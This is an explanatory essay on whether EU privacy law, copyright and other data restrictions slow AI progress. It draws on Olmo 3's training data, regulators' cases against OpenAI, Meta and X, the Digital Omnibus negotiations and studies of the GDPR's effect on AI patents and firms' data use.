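# Would restricting data collection slow AI progress, and would slower progress be safer?

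## What data goes into an AI system, and what can restrict its collection?

A data restriction is any legal, contractual or technical limit on what data an AI developer may collect or train on. Examples include privacy statutes, copyright, a website's block on automated visitors and a forum's terms of use. Opponents of strict privacy law often say that it would stall AI, since current models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about people. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI reply that they would welcome a slower pace. Both sides assume that restricting data slows AI, but they seldom specify whose AI it would slow or how.

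### The data behind a language model

A large language model learns to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it processes a huge corpus token by token (a token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word). Post-training then uses demonstrations, ratings and tasks to shape what the model does. Commercial developers describe their data only in outline. Olmo 3 is the easiest model to follow from start to finish because the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released it in 2025 together with its training data. It was not a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, but its sources are much the same as those of other open models.

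Most of Olmo 3's pretraining data was web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name collects and gives away. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that the whole archive holds over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths and languages other than English cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, so about 96% of the documents were gone before the team chose what to train on. The final pretraining mix was 5.93 trillion tokens, with 76.1% from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from code on GitHub, and the rest from mathematical pages, papers and a small amount of Wikipedia.

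It is hard to measure how much of this data is personal, meaning that it relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Researchers can count the parts that follow a pattern. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) estimated that C4, a widely used filtered web corpus, holds 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. These strings make up a tiny share of the tokens, but a name in a news story or a signed comment is also personal data, and no pattern search finds all of those. Cleaning also leaves some personal data behind. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images and estimated that it contained at least 136,000 pictures of people's résumés and 100 million or more real faces that the curators' blurring tool had missed.

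Olmo 3's pretraining mix does not include licensed books or news. Information about the use of such material has to come from commercial developers, which EU law now requires to publish summaries of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists commercially licensed text and images, private datasets from other third parties, and "acquired physical texts". Publishers and data brokers hold this material and sell access to it. The personal data in it is mostly the names of authors and details about the people they write about, though a private dataset from a broker could contain almost anything.

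Developers hold their users' conversations themselves. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. Anthropic uses the chats of people who allow it or who send feedback. Nearly all of this is personal data, because each conversation is tied to an account and people tell chatbots about their health and marriages.

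Expert demonstrations are examples that people are paid to write. OpenAI describes working with "experienced professionals" on data that represents real office tasks. The developer or its vendor owns the demonstrations, which need not contain any personal data except the worker's identity. The same is true of most reinforcement learning (RL) environments. These are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, and a model produces its own training data by practising on them. Developers and specialist contractors build these environments. Olmo 3's RL tasks include mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and code that has to pass tests.

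Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. Between pretraining and post-training, Olmo 3 was trained on an extra 100 billion tokens, about 57% of which were synthetic, going by the labels in the team's own breakdown. One set, "Reddit To Flashcards", made up 5.9% of the tokens in this stage. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate data for GPT-6 Astra. Whoever runs the generating model holds the output, which may contain personal data, depending on the input and how freely the model rewrote it.

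That extra stage amounts to less than 2% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. Yet Ettinger and colleagues report that task-like data has an outsized effect on test results, so token counts are a poor guide to which data matters. For frontier models, even exact token counts are missing. OpenAI ticks a box for "more than 10 trillion" and gives no breakdown by source. AIAL, a research group that grades these disclosures, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Any claim about how much a given restriction would affect a frontier developer is therefore partly a guess.

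### Privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the privacy law that comes up most in this debate. It covers personal data even if the person has made it public, and four of its concepts are relevant to training.

To use personal data, the developer needs a legal basis from a fixed list. Consent, the best known, is nearly useless for scraped text because the scraper has no contact with the people concerned. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the regulators' latest draft guidance effectively rules it out. That leaves legitimate interest, which allows data to be used without consent if the use is necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh the interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, set out a three-step test for this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain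 data protection aspects* (2024). The developer must identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real; show that no less intrusive way of pursuing it exists; and weigh it against the interests of the people in the data, taking into account what they could reasonably expect to happen to their words.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) had a comment deadline of 30 October 2026. They also cover developers who download data that someone else scraped, as the law firm Sidley explains in *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), so taking pages from an archive instead of crawling them does not avoid the GDPR.

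Purpose limitation bars a firm from collecting data for one purpose and then reusing it for an incompatible one. It most restricts companies with large customer databases. California has a similar rule. Stanford HAI's *Regulating AI Through Data Privacy* (2022) gives the example of a business that wants to train a model on data it collected for something else. The business needs explicit consent if the new use is incompatible with the original purpose.

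Minimisation means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. France's regulator, the CNIL, expects scrapers to define their criteria in advance and to leave out health, financial and location data that they do not need, according to Clifford Chance's *Web Scraping for AI Development* (2025). When Olmo 3's team filtered PDFs for sensitive personal data, the filter removed 4.9% of the documents. The team used two small language models to sort the PDFs by type and sensitivity, so that a conference paper listing its authors' employers was kept and a bank statement was removed. This was one collection of mostly academic files, and a crawl of social networks would presumably lose more.

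The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted. A record is easy to delete from a dataset, but a trained model does not store its training data as separate records. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from training data and gave models the text that came just before each one. Pythia-6.9b, an open research model, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest model in the same family reproduced 2.7%. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out that the EDPB's draft acknowledges that what a model has learned cannot easily be unlearned. In 2024, the EDPB took the view that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. If a model passes that test and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does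 not apply to its operation, but it still covers any personal data the developer collects from users after deployment.

### Copyright, opt-outs and platform terms

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the underlying facts. It therefore covers books, journalism, code and most web text beyond short snippets, whether or not they contain information about a person. EU law permits copying for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. American developers rely on fair use, and courts are still deciding how far it covers AI training.

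An opt-out is a signal by a website or a person that their data should not be used for training. Websites usually put it in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers should avoid which pages. Hong and colleagues note that the protocol has no legal force of its own, though both OpenAI and Anthropic state that their crawlers respect it. Paywalls and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that distinguish people from programs) go further and block crawlers. All of these work much better on future crawls than on existing copies. For example, the image set that Hong and colleagues audited draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, but many sites began to exclude AI crawlers only in 2023. OpenAI says it also applies opt-out signals to public datasets, where those signals are available.

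Platform terms are contracts, and they can restrict material that the platform does not own. AIAL mentions the best-known dispute, in which Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged scraping of its users' comments. Contract terms can also apply to synthetic data. The Olmo team liked SwallowMath, a set of mathematics pages rewritten by Meta's Llama models, but it came with licence restrictions. So the team used the same prompt to rewrite the same kind of source text with a different model, Qwen3. Making this substitute took extra work but did not reduce performance. In short training tests, it raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for SwallowMath.

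The reach of each kind of restriction differs a good deal from one kind of data to the next:

| Data | Privacy law | Copyright | Opt-outs and blocking | Platform terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Wherever a person is identifiable | Most of it | Directly | Forums and social networks above all |
| Licensed books and news | People named in the text | Fully, and the licence settles it | Paywalls, for anyone without a licence | The licence itself |
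| User conversations | Almost entirely | Rarely an obstacle | The user's own settings | The developer's own terms |
| Expert demonstrations | The worker's details | Settled in the work contract | No | No |
| RL environments | Barely | Only if they copy protected material | No | Only if they copy a live service |
| Synthetic data | If personal details survive the rewriting | Unsettled | Only through the source text | Licence of the generating model |

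### One forum post

Suppose an AI developer wants a post from a public patients' forum in which a woman in Lyon says, under her own name, that a drug made her ill, and mentions the doctor who prescribed it. Hong and colleagues distinguish between the person the data is about, the copyright owner, the uploader and the site's host. The woman has the first three roles. The doctor is also a person the data is about, but had no part in uploading it. The forum's operator is the host.

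The developer needs a legal basis for using both people's data, and the woman's illness is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The developer also needs a copyright exception or a licence for her text. The forum's robots.txt may exclude its crawler, and the terms of use may forbid scraping. Mondaq's *Web Scraping for AI Training in France* explains that the CNIL considers the kind of site when it asks whether people could reasonably expect such a use of their words. Hogan Lovells' *Processing personal data while developing an AI system* adds that terms of use, robots.txt and CAPTCHAs count too, so robots.txt has some legal weight under privacy law even though it isn't binding by itself.

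No single permission is enough to use the post. The woman's consent does not cover her doctor, and a contract with the operator does not provide a legal basis under the GDPR. Removing both names would solve much of the privacy problem, but the copyright and the terms of service would still apply. The developer could instead have a model rewrite the thread as a question and answer about the drug's side effects, without mentioning anyone, and keep most of the useful information.

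### What "slowing AI" can mean

People use "slower AI progress" to mean at least four outcomes. A region may end up with fewer AI firms, patents or investments than it otherwise would. Products may reach that region later because a company delays a launch while it talks to regulators. One developer may build a weaker model than it could have built with more data. Or the capability of the world's most advanced models may rise more slowly. Capability means what a model can do, as measured by tests or by the length of the tasks it completes. The word "slowdown" is best kept for this worldwide effect, and it does not include a halt, in which the gains stop.

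European innovation can suffer without slowing progress at the frontier of AI. If a French start-up never opens, Europe loses a firm, but the models developed in San Francisco are unaffected. Releasing a chatbot six months late in Berlin does not change its capabilities. Even a large developer that falls behind changes the worldwide rate of progress only if it was at the frontier or others were building on its work. So even solid evidence of damage to European innovation does not establish that the frontier has slowed, and worries about catastrophe are mostly about the frontier.

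### The chain from restriction to risk

That worry centres on alignment and loss of control. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, redirect or shut down the AI systems they have built. The argument that a privacy law would make loss of control less likely depends on three steps, each of which can fail: the law reduces the amount of usable data, having less data slows gains in capability, and slower gains lower the risk.

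1. **The restriction binds.** Developers may already hold copies of the data, ignore the rule, or train in a country where it does not apply.
2. **Usable data shrinks.** The restricted part may be small, or easy to replace with licensed, synthetic or purpose-built data. Developers also throw away most of what they crawl, so a loss of raw pages is a smaller loss of training text.
3. **Capability gains slow.** Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and its amount of training data, imply that less data costs something. Experiments that train models with and without opted-out pages give a more direct reading. But a developer can also make up the difference with more computing power or better methods.
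4. **Risk falls.** Extra time helps if people use it to make models safer or to put safeguards in place. It does not help if the restriction holds back the more careful developers and lets less careful ones catch up.

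## Why is privacy law said to stall AI, and what is the reply?

The claim that privacy law stalls AI is mostly about Europe. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the best-known version in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report he wrote for the European Commission. He argued that limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and make it harder to build the large, integrated datasets that AI models learn from. He said this put EU firms behind American ones, which assemble huge datasets privately, and Chinese ones, which can rely on central institutions to pool data. Draghi also blamed scarce venture capital and a fragmented market. His few sentences on data combine several arguments that need different evidence, since a firm can lose data and still keep up, or fall behind for other reasons.

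### Lost data and poorly served Europeans

The most direct argument is that privacy law takes inputs away from developers. It assumes that more data makes a better model, that developers cannot easily replace personal data, and that the law keeps them from using it. Meta argued along these lines in June 2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main privacy regulator in the EU, asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024), Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation". It wrote that without local posts, its models would not properly understand Europe's languages, cultures and current topics, and it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience".

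The complaint about a second-rate experience can be true even if the model is no worse at other things. A model trained without Bavarians' Facebook posts may interpret Bavarian humour poorly and still be just as good at mathematics. Europeans have a reason to care about that, but it has little to do with how fast the most advanced models improve.

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, opposes loosening privacy law for the sake of AI. In *The Great Scrape* (2024), he and Woodrow Hartzog argued that scraping personal data violates nearly every principle of privacy law, including consent, transparency and purpose limitation. They concluded that the practice has to change, and that lawmakers should allow such scraping only where it serves the public interest. Their reply is based on rights. They accept that a well-enforced privacy law would deprive developers of some data, and leave open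 how much worse the models would be.

The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, disputes that developers need the data. In May 2025, when Meta was about to start training on Europeans' posts, noyb said that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had no access to social media data and still outperformed Meta. This was slightly overstated, because OpenAI had signed a licence with Reddit a year earlier, but neither firm had Facebook's or Instagram's archives. Meta itself had said in 2024 that it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe without local data. The European version was late and had fewer features than the American one, but Meta launched it in 41 countries in March 2025, two months before it started training on Europeans' posts.

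### Cost and uncertainty

A law can also slow developers without depriving them of data, if compliance is expensive enough. The European Commission used this argument when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, in November 2025. According to a draft published by Table.Media, the changes were meant to cut unnecessary administrative costs and make more data available, which the Commission considers necessary for digital businesses to be competitive.

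Industry bodies make the same case more bluntly. In September 2026, the Hungarian IT association IVSZ and twelve other organisations, mostly business groups from Central and Eastern Europe, wrote to EU ministers. In IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), they complain that developers face "lengthy, costly, and uncertain assessments" that discourage them from building AI products in the EU. They worry most about start-ups and other small firms. This worry has some basis, because a legal assessment costs a firm of ten people roughly as much as it costs a firm of ten thousand, and so takes a much larger share of the small firm's budget.

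Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping, a developer should consider before a crawl whether synthetic data would do, and should exclude sites that clearly object. Afterwards it should filter out or replace personal details where it can. The draft also recommends adding timestamps and checking the data for accuracy. But the developer may not have to notify each person individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Without that exception, nobody could lawfully scrape the web at scale. Some of this work overlaps with the cleaning that developers such as Olmo 3's team do anyway to get a better model.

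The business groups' letter contains no estimate of these costs and no example of a product that a firm abandoned because of them. It is evidence of what the associations want, and reasonable evidence of what annoys their members, but it cannot show how much AI development the GDPR prevents.

Another complaint is that the law is uncertain. A firm may be willing to pay for an assessment and still not know whether a regulator will accept it. The GDPR leaves much to case-by-case judgement, and authorities in different countries can judge differently. Mikolaj Barczentewicz, a legal scholar who favours reform, mostly blames the regulators. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), he argues that their "maximalist readings" of the law made reform necessary. Such uncertainty can lead a firm to withhold models from Europe. In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2, a family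 of models with free downloads, but its licence denied people and companies based in the EU the versions that could process images. Developers elsewhere could use them. Meta had said earlier that summer that the European regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri agrees that uncertainty is harmful, but in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) he argues that governments should write better rules instead of removing them, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and unclear liability paralyses firms. This is a good answer to someone who wants to abolish privacy law, but a weaker one to IVSZ and its allies, who are already asking for a clear rule and want it to be permissive.

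### The race with the United States and China

Draghi's comparison with America and China leads to the most politically influential argument, which is that if Europe restricts data and its rivals do not, the rivals will win. This argument works only if the restriction deprives European developers of something important, the rivals are free of similar restrictions, and the resulting lead lasts long enough to matter.

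Abiri calls this reasoning "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety oversight in exchange for dominance in AI. He rejects it for three reasons. First, he argues that a lead will not last because capabilities spread quickly. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Second, he denies that deregulation reliably speeds up innovation, and points to environmental standards, which in his view helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Third, he argues that a race without safeguards makes every country less secure, for example by making it easier to build biological weapons.

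The figures on the performance gap support part of this. If a rival can catch up in a year, permanently losing rights is a large sacrifice for a temporary advantage. But a government that expects the next year to be decisive will still want the lead. Whether rival states could agree to slow down together depends on their incentives. Abiri also writes mainly about safety oversight, and his argument does not show that a privacy law has no drawbacks or that it makes anyone safer.

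China also has a privacy law. Its Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021 and, like the GDPR, requires a legal basis for using personal data. The permitted bases include consent but no general equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interest. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply the same requirement to training data. A Chinese developer may therefore have fewer legal options than a European one, but the law allows reasonable use of information that people have already made public, and the authorities can choose not to enforce it against favoured firms. So Chinese developers do face restrictions, but the existence of the law does not show that they face as much friction as developers in Europe.

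The GDPR also covers foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU, which is why most of the well-known cases involve American developers. In January 2025, Italy's regulator also ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Loosening the law would therefore help foreign firms too. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement on the proposed changes to the GDPR, predicts that foreign firms would gain most, since few EU companies have as much data or capital as their American competitors. It adds that data which European firms process on foreign platforms could end up with American or Chinese developers. The claim that foreign firms would gain most is strongest for user data, because Google and Meta already hold decades of it, and weaker for public web pages, which a European start-up can also crawl.

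### What regulators and courts have stopped

Enforcement cases are one way to test how much privacy law has slowed AI. In the first case, in March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age check. Neither the order nor the changes required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which it had released two weeks before the order.

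The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found, among other violations, that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. Italy's case still caused a short interruption and some lasting changes to the product.

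The next two cases came from Ireland, where most large American technology companies have their European headquarters. In June 2024 the privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries about Meta's plan to train on public posts by adults in the EU. Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). In August the DPC took X to the Irish High Court over its chatbot Grok. X undertook not to use personal data from Europeans' public posts between 7 May and 1 August 2024 for training, and in September it made the undertaking permanent. It covered less than three months of posts from one region. The DPC opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training data in April 2025.

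The Irish regulator also asked the EDPB for a common European position, which it published that December as Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can in principle support both the development and the use of AI models, which gave developers a workable route to lawful training. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) points out that the EDPB did not make legitimate interest a default, so each developer still has to pass the three-step test with its own data and purpose. The opinion also covered models already trained unlawfully. A regulator can order corrections and, in a serious case, the deletion of the model itself. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, however, the unlawful training does not by itself make later use unlawful.

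Meta took that route. It changed its notices to users and made its objection form easier to use, and in April 2025 it announced that training would begin at the end of May. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta started training four days later. The judges took the preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no milder method would be equally effective, since Meta could not fully anonymise so much data. They also counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that Meta removed direct identifiers, and that users could object or make their posts private. Because these were urgent proceedings, the court did not examine the evidence as it would have in a full trial, and courts in other countries may disagree.

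The pause lasted just under a year, during which Meta released Llama 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 4 without the European posts it had planned to use. The regulators delayed the use of one source of data and got users better information and a way to object. No developer in the three cases had to destroy a trained model.

This record is evidence against the strong version of the stalling claim, that privacy law stops AI developers from training on personal data. But it is a poor test of deterrence, because it leaves out start-ups that nobody founded and datasets that cautious legal departments decided not to buy. To detect those losses, economists have to compare firms and investment before and after the law, or where it applies and where it does not.

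### From Article 88c to Article 88 bis

Readers disagree about whether the Digital Omnibus would write the EDPB's position on legitimate interest into the GDPR or go beyond it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal included a new Article 88c, which would let developers rely on legitimate interest when they need personal data to develop or operate AI. The employers' federation BusinessEurope and two technology associations welcomed the "pragmatic adjustments", Stieffatre reported in *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*.

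A February 2026 compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, kept the article. By mid-April the governments had turned against it, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In May the Council's presidency moved it to a recital, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but does not create a rule of its own. At the end of June, Germany and seven other states asked for more time, and the Council took the package off its agenda, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the presidency in July and put the provision back on 3 September as Article 88 bis.

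The governments agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and published the text the next day. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), but noyb names Germany as a supporter of the AI article. Both can be right, because the vote was on the whole package, and Rudl reports that Germany objected to the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

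The Council's version differs from the Commission's in several ways:

| | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88 bis |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest counts | The organisation using the data | That organisation or a third party |
| Activities covered | Development and operation of AI | The same, with "operation" still undefined |
| Link to the AI Act's definition of an AI system | In the article | Only in a recital |
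| Right to object | Unconditional | The GDPR's ordinary right, which has exceptions |

The reference to third parties matters for licensing. Suppose the operator of the patients' forum in Lyon wants to sell its users' posts to an AI developer. Read literally, the Commission's wording would not have allowed the operator to rely on the article, because the interest in building a model belongs to the developer. European Law Blog explains that the Council has closed this gap.

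By contrast, the Council's change to the right to object would give people less protection than the Commission proposed. The Commission would have let anyone object without giving a reason. TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* (2026) reports that the Council refers instead to the existing right in Article 21 of the GDPR. Under that article, people must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and a developer with compelling reasons can continue using their data.

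noyb reads Article 88 bis as a near-total release from the law. It claims that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they use personal data "in the context of AI", and Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The wording does not go that far. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) printed a version from September under which processing "may be carried out for a legitimate interest" in accordance with the existing GDPR provision. That provision contains the tests of necessity and balance. TecnoAndroid also reports a clarification in the Council's text that developing or running an AI system is not in itself a legitimate interest, so a company would still have to explain what it needs the data for.

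European Law Blog makes a more careful criticism. The three-step test would remain, but lawmakers would have partly settled the first step in advance for a whole family of technologies. A regulator who already accepts AI development as a proper purpose may then be more willing to find that the data is necessary and that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. The proposed article also departs from the GDPR's principle of technological neutrality, under which the rules should not depend on the technique a company uses. Schrems warned that personalised advertising which now requires consent might become lawful if a company used AI to do it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

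Defenders of the change describe it as modest. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said that it would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that AI providers already often rely on legitimate interest and that the proposed article would settle the dispute over this practice. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an analysis from June, predicts that the Commission's version would bring little practical relief because companies would still have to assess each case.

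If the defenders are right that Article 88 bis mostly confirms current practice, then current law was not stopping much training, and the claim that it stalls AI is weaker. Industry can still argue that legal uncertainty was a burden and that removing it would help. But it cannot easily argue both that the reform changes almost nothing and that Europe's future in AI depends on it. noyb has the opposite problem. If the reform would allow far more personal data to be used, then existing law must have been preventing much of that use, yet Meta has been training on Europeans' posts since May 2025.

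The rules may also remain unclear. The Brussels think tank CERRE complained in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that the Commission had not defined the "operation" of AI, and the Council has not fixed this. European Law Blog found three different wordings for the use of AI in the text of 2 October. The definition matters because operating a chatbot involves the prompts people type, often about someone else, whereas developing one may involve only old web pages.

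Two other parts of the package could affect training as much as Article 88 bis does. One is an exception for sensitive data, such as information about health, that ends up in a dataset by accident. According to IVSZ, developers must try to avoid collecting such data, identify any that they do collect, and delete it or, where deletion is not feasible, protect it. The exception could cover a developer that crawls the web and picks up a few posts about people's health, but presumably not one that deliberately collects a patients' forum, because it would not be collecting the health data by accident.

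The other part concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that under a proposed Article 25a, the same records could be personal data for the organisation that can reconnect the codes to people, but not for an independent recipient that has no realistic means of doing so. An AI developer that bought such records might then be able to train on them outside the GDPR, without relying on legitimate interest. This would depend largely on how easily the developer could identify people by combining the records with other data.

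None of this is law yet, because the Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission. Rudl and Cornelißen expect Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. In June, a joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the institutions agree, developers in Europe have to work with the existing three-step test and the EDPB's interpretation of it.

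## Did the GDPR reduce AI innovation in Europe?

Economists have used data on patents, investment and cloud computing to estimate the losses that don't show up in enforcement cases, and most find that the GDPR did some harm. Their estimates of the reduction in AI patents range from about 1% to 10%. Almost all of their data end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### Comparing Europe with other regions

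Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares how much Europe changed after May 2018 with how much America changed over the same period. This accounts for AI growing everywhere and for Europe already being behind. Suppose European firms filed 100 AI patents per year before the law and 150 after it, while American firms went from 200 to 320, a 60% increase. If Europe had grown at the same rate, its firms would have filed 160, so the estimated effect of the law is a loss of 10 patents per year, or about 6%.

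Europe's patents still rose by half in this example. A finding that the GDPR "reduced" innovation nearly always means that Europe grew more slowly than the comparison group. The estimate depends on the assumption that both regions would have grown at the same rate without the law. Researchers can check whether the regions' trends matched before the law, but they cannot rule out that something else made them diverge afterwards.

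### AI patents

The 10% figure comes from Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau's *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (2025). They counted 559,962 American AI patents from inventors in 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. They compared EU members with countries that have looser privacy laws, leaving out six countries, including Japan and South Korea, whose laws are about as strict as the GDPR. After adjusting for research spending, population, economic growth and earlier AI patents, they reported that EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than expected from the comparison.

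This estimate is slightly too high even if the model is right. The model works in logarithms, so its coefficient of −0.108 means a fall of 10.2%, while reading the coefficient directly as a percentage gives 10.8%. The difference is small here, but the same shortcut elsewhere in the paper produces an impossible fall in patents of "approximately 103%" for countries with a low score on a cultural scale called indulgence. The correct figure is about 64%.

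The starting date is a bigger problem. Yoon and colleagues measure the effect from 2011, when the EU's data protection supervisor called for a comprehensive reform, five years before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. They argue that inventors respond to the rules they expect, and find no difference in trend between the two groups from 2003 to 2010. But the European Commission published its proposal only in January 2012, so inventors had little to respond to in 2011. The euro area was also in a debt crisis at the time. And deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, took off from 2012, led by American companies.

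Yoon and colleagues report that the result holds if they use 2016 or 2018 as the starting date instead. This is only limited reassurance, because a later starting date would also show a loss if Europe had been slipping since 2011 for some other reason.

Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, also looked at what kind of AI people were patenting. They used patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021, and compared applicants by their exposure to EU markets, so a firm outside Europe can count as exposed.

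*Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review of this literature by Martin and von Grafenstein, describes two groups of AI methods, sorted by how much data each method needs. The data-intensive group includes deep learning. The data-saving group includes rule-based systems, in which people write the rules, and Bayesian methods, which start from explicit assumptions and update them as evidence comes in, so a few examples can be enough. It also includes synthetic data and transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a model trained for one task to another.

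After the GDPR, EU companies filed 1.6% more data-saving patents and 1.5% fewer data-intensive ones, and their total AI patents fell by 1.1%. Firms based in the EU accounted for most of the shift. Frey and colleagues found that inventors worldwide had moved heavily towards data-intensive methods during the 2010s, so the shift went against the global trend. It was too small to make Europe a leader in data-saving AI, and Martin and von Grafenstein note that American companies kept a wide lead in data-saving patents too.

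The estimate of about 1% is more credible than the estimate of 10%, because it starts from the GDPR itself and uses differences in exposure between firms, not only between countries. But the division between data-intensive and data-saving methods fits today's AI less well than it fit the AI of 2015. A large language model is built with deep learning and then adapted through transfer learning, and many developers also use synthetic data. Transfer learning reduces the data needed to adapt a model, but someone still has to collect the corpus for pretraining. A rise in "data-saving" patents therefore does not show that Europe learned to do without large datasets.

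*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel from 2011 to 2021 and found no statistically significant change in the number or type of AI patents. With only five countries, it would probably have missed an effect of 1%. Its comparison group also included Israel, which Yoon and colleagues excluded because its law is so similar to the GDPR.

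### Why dearer data barely raised costs

Patents record only a small part of what firms do with data. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues measured data use more directly in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026). A global cloud provider gave them monthly records from 2015 to 2021 of how many gigabytes tens of thousands of firms stored and how many hours of computing they used. They compared firms that operated only within the EU with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison implied.

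The researchers then calculated that data would have to become 22% more expensive for firms to react in this way. The increase was 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers, and it was smaller for larger firms. Yet total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. In the original version, Demirer and colleagues had estimated that data costs rose by 20% and production costs by 0.1% to 0.5%.

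When data becomes 22% more expensive, a firm's total costs rise by much less. Out of every €100 that firms in the sample spend on data and computing, about €23 pays for data, so the increase adds roughly €5, or 5%. Demirer and colleagues use estimates for individual firms and get a slightly smaller rise of 3.9%. Data and computing are a small part of a firm's total costs, next to wages, buildings and equipment, so total costs rise by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing.

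Firms did not avoid the cost by replacing data with computing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that if data becomes 10% more expensive relative to computing, firms reduce the ratio of data to computing by only 3% to 4%. Extra computing is of little use to a firm with less data to process. The overall cost stayed low because data was a small part of firms' budgets, but it still adds up to an estimated €18.1 billion a year across all EU firms in these industries.

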